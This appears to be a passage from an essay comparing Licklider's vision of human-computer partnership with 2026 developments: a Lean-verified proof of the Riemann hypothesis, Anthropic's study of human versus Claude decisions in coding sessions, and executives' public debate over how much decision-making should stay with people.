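Machines also did most of the checking. Alpöge released the proof without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The volunteers who maintain the language certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Several independent programs had checked the steps, and two others had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matched a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted beforehand.

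People's part in the checking was to make sure the computer had answered the right question. This still matters, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would be worth much less. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that its computer-checked statements matched the original problems.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, who says of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a proof and finding the right version of it.

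People may keep this job longer than the job of proving theorems, but they already share it with AI. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof, dated two days after the announcement. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems. It is far from finished, since it relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

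### Software

Machines write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still steer most of the work. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). The next month, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

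The most detailed evidence on who decides what comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Some 235,000 people took part between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model read each session, list the meaningful decisions, and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

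Licklider wanted people to instruct computers by stating goals, but Karpathy observed in 2023 that most programming still meant spelling out the steps. The people in Anthropic's study mostly said what they wanted, and Claude took about ten actions for each instruction.

People who knew their subject got more out of Claude. When the person seemed to be a novice, 15 per cent of sessions ended in verified success, meaning there was hard evidence such as passing tests. For people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task, 28 to 33 per cent did. Having a software job made much less difference: in sessions that produced code, people in those jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

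The study shows that people did most of the planning, but it can't show that they planned better than Claude would have, because Anthropic did not compare their plans with Claude's. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it left out sessions that ran without a person present. Those sessions are a substantial share of use, and people presumably decide less in them.

In February 2026 Amodei, citing chess as a precedent, said that software engineering was in a "centaur phase", in which an engineer with an AI does better than either alone. He said the phase might be "very brief", by which he meant perhaps only a few years, according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*.

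Some programmers disagreed. In the comments under Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, one argued that an engineer needs a knowledge of real life that language models will never have. Another wrote that most of his work is figuring out what to do, and that the coding is simple once he knows. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the second programmer identified a weakness in the comparison with chess, where the rules already define what counts as winning.

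Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, took a position between Amodei and the critics. Munis (2026) reports in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* that Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand for months, but still checked Claude's work because he did not think anyone could yet be "totally hands-off". He enjoyed figuring out what to build, but expected that in a year or two engineers would no longer need to understand the principles underneath their code.

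Google DeepMind's 88 per cent suggests that the centaur phase had not ended by October. This is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, which had given the phase a few years. The figure also counts a person who rescues a bad design the same as one who gives a small nudge, so it could stay high even as people contributed less.

### Which jobs have changed hands

The table compares some of the jobs Licklider gave to people with who does them now.

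| Job he gave to people | Mathematics in 2026 | Software in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People, almost always | People, mostly |
| Finding a method | People and machines, with machines doing more and more | Machines, for most of the details |
| Judging the result | Machines check the proof, people check the question | Automatic tests, with people reading some of the code |
| Rescuing work that goes wrong | Too few published cases to tell | Both, and expert users do better than novices |

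In Anthropic's study of software work, when a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices were also far more likely to give up without writing any code. People who understand the task are apparently still useful for handling the unexpected, as Licklider thought they would be.

Machines have not taken over tasks in the order Licklider's wording suggests. They now do much of the heuristic work, while the task people have kept most completely is setting goals, which he gave to them "at least in the early years".

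One reason may be that engineers can most easily train and test a machine where a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar point in a passage Mowshowitz reprints, arguing that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A computer can test whether a proof is valid or a program runs, but no test can settle whether the theorem was worth proving.

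If this is the reason, mathematics and software are a poor guide to how soon the interim will end in other fields, because a historian or a town planner has no equivalent of Lean. According to Axios, nearly half of AI agent activity was still in software engineering early in 2026.

### Who should set the goals

In November 2026 the heads of several large AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making should stay with people. Mills reported that some of Anthropic's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

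Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In 2024 Amodei imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people, which would reverse the roles in Licklider's partnership. In February 2026 he said people would want AI to take over where lives or safety were at stake, and that society would need time to adapt. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

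His rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Elon Musk expected people to become "like pet Labradors", but he has also backed technology to link human brains to computers so that people could keep an advantage, a far more literal symbiosis than Licklider's.

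Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought that giving it more freedom to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish was clearly desirable in many cases. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

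Amodei's distinction is close to the one between thinking better than people and having power over them. Licklider conceded only that machines would think better, but a machine that does enough of the thinking may acquire some of the power. Deciding which cancer to work on first, for instance, is partly deciding whose lives to save. If people leave thousands of such choices to machines because the machines choose well, the machines will be setting a good deal of policy without anyone having voted for them to do so.

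In a Harvard lecture, OpenAI executive Dean Ball said that most of the AI industry expects machines to take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people expect this because they think it is "inevitable", not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). He urged his audience to reject that expectation.

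On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed preventing that outcome by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A few days earlier, Amodei had similarly suggested that it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

Licklider treated the length of the interim as something to estimate, because it depended on how quickly engineers made progress. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, people would partly choose its length. Every company and country that could build such a system would have to keep to the limit, even though each could gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. Altman and Brockman noted that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.
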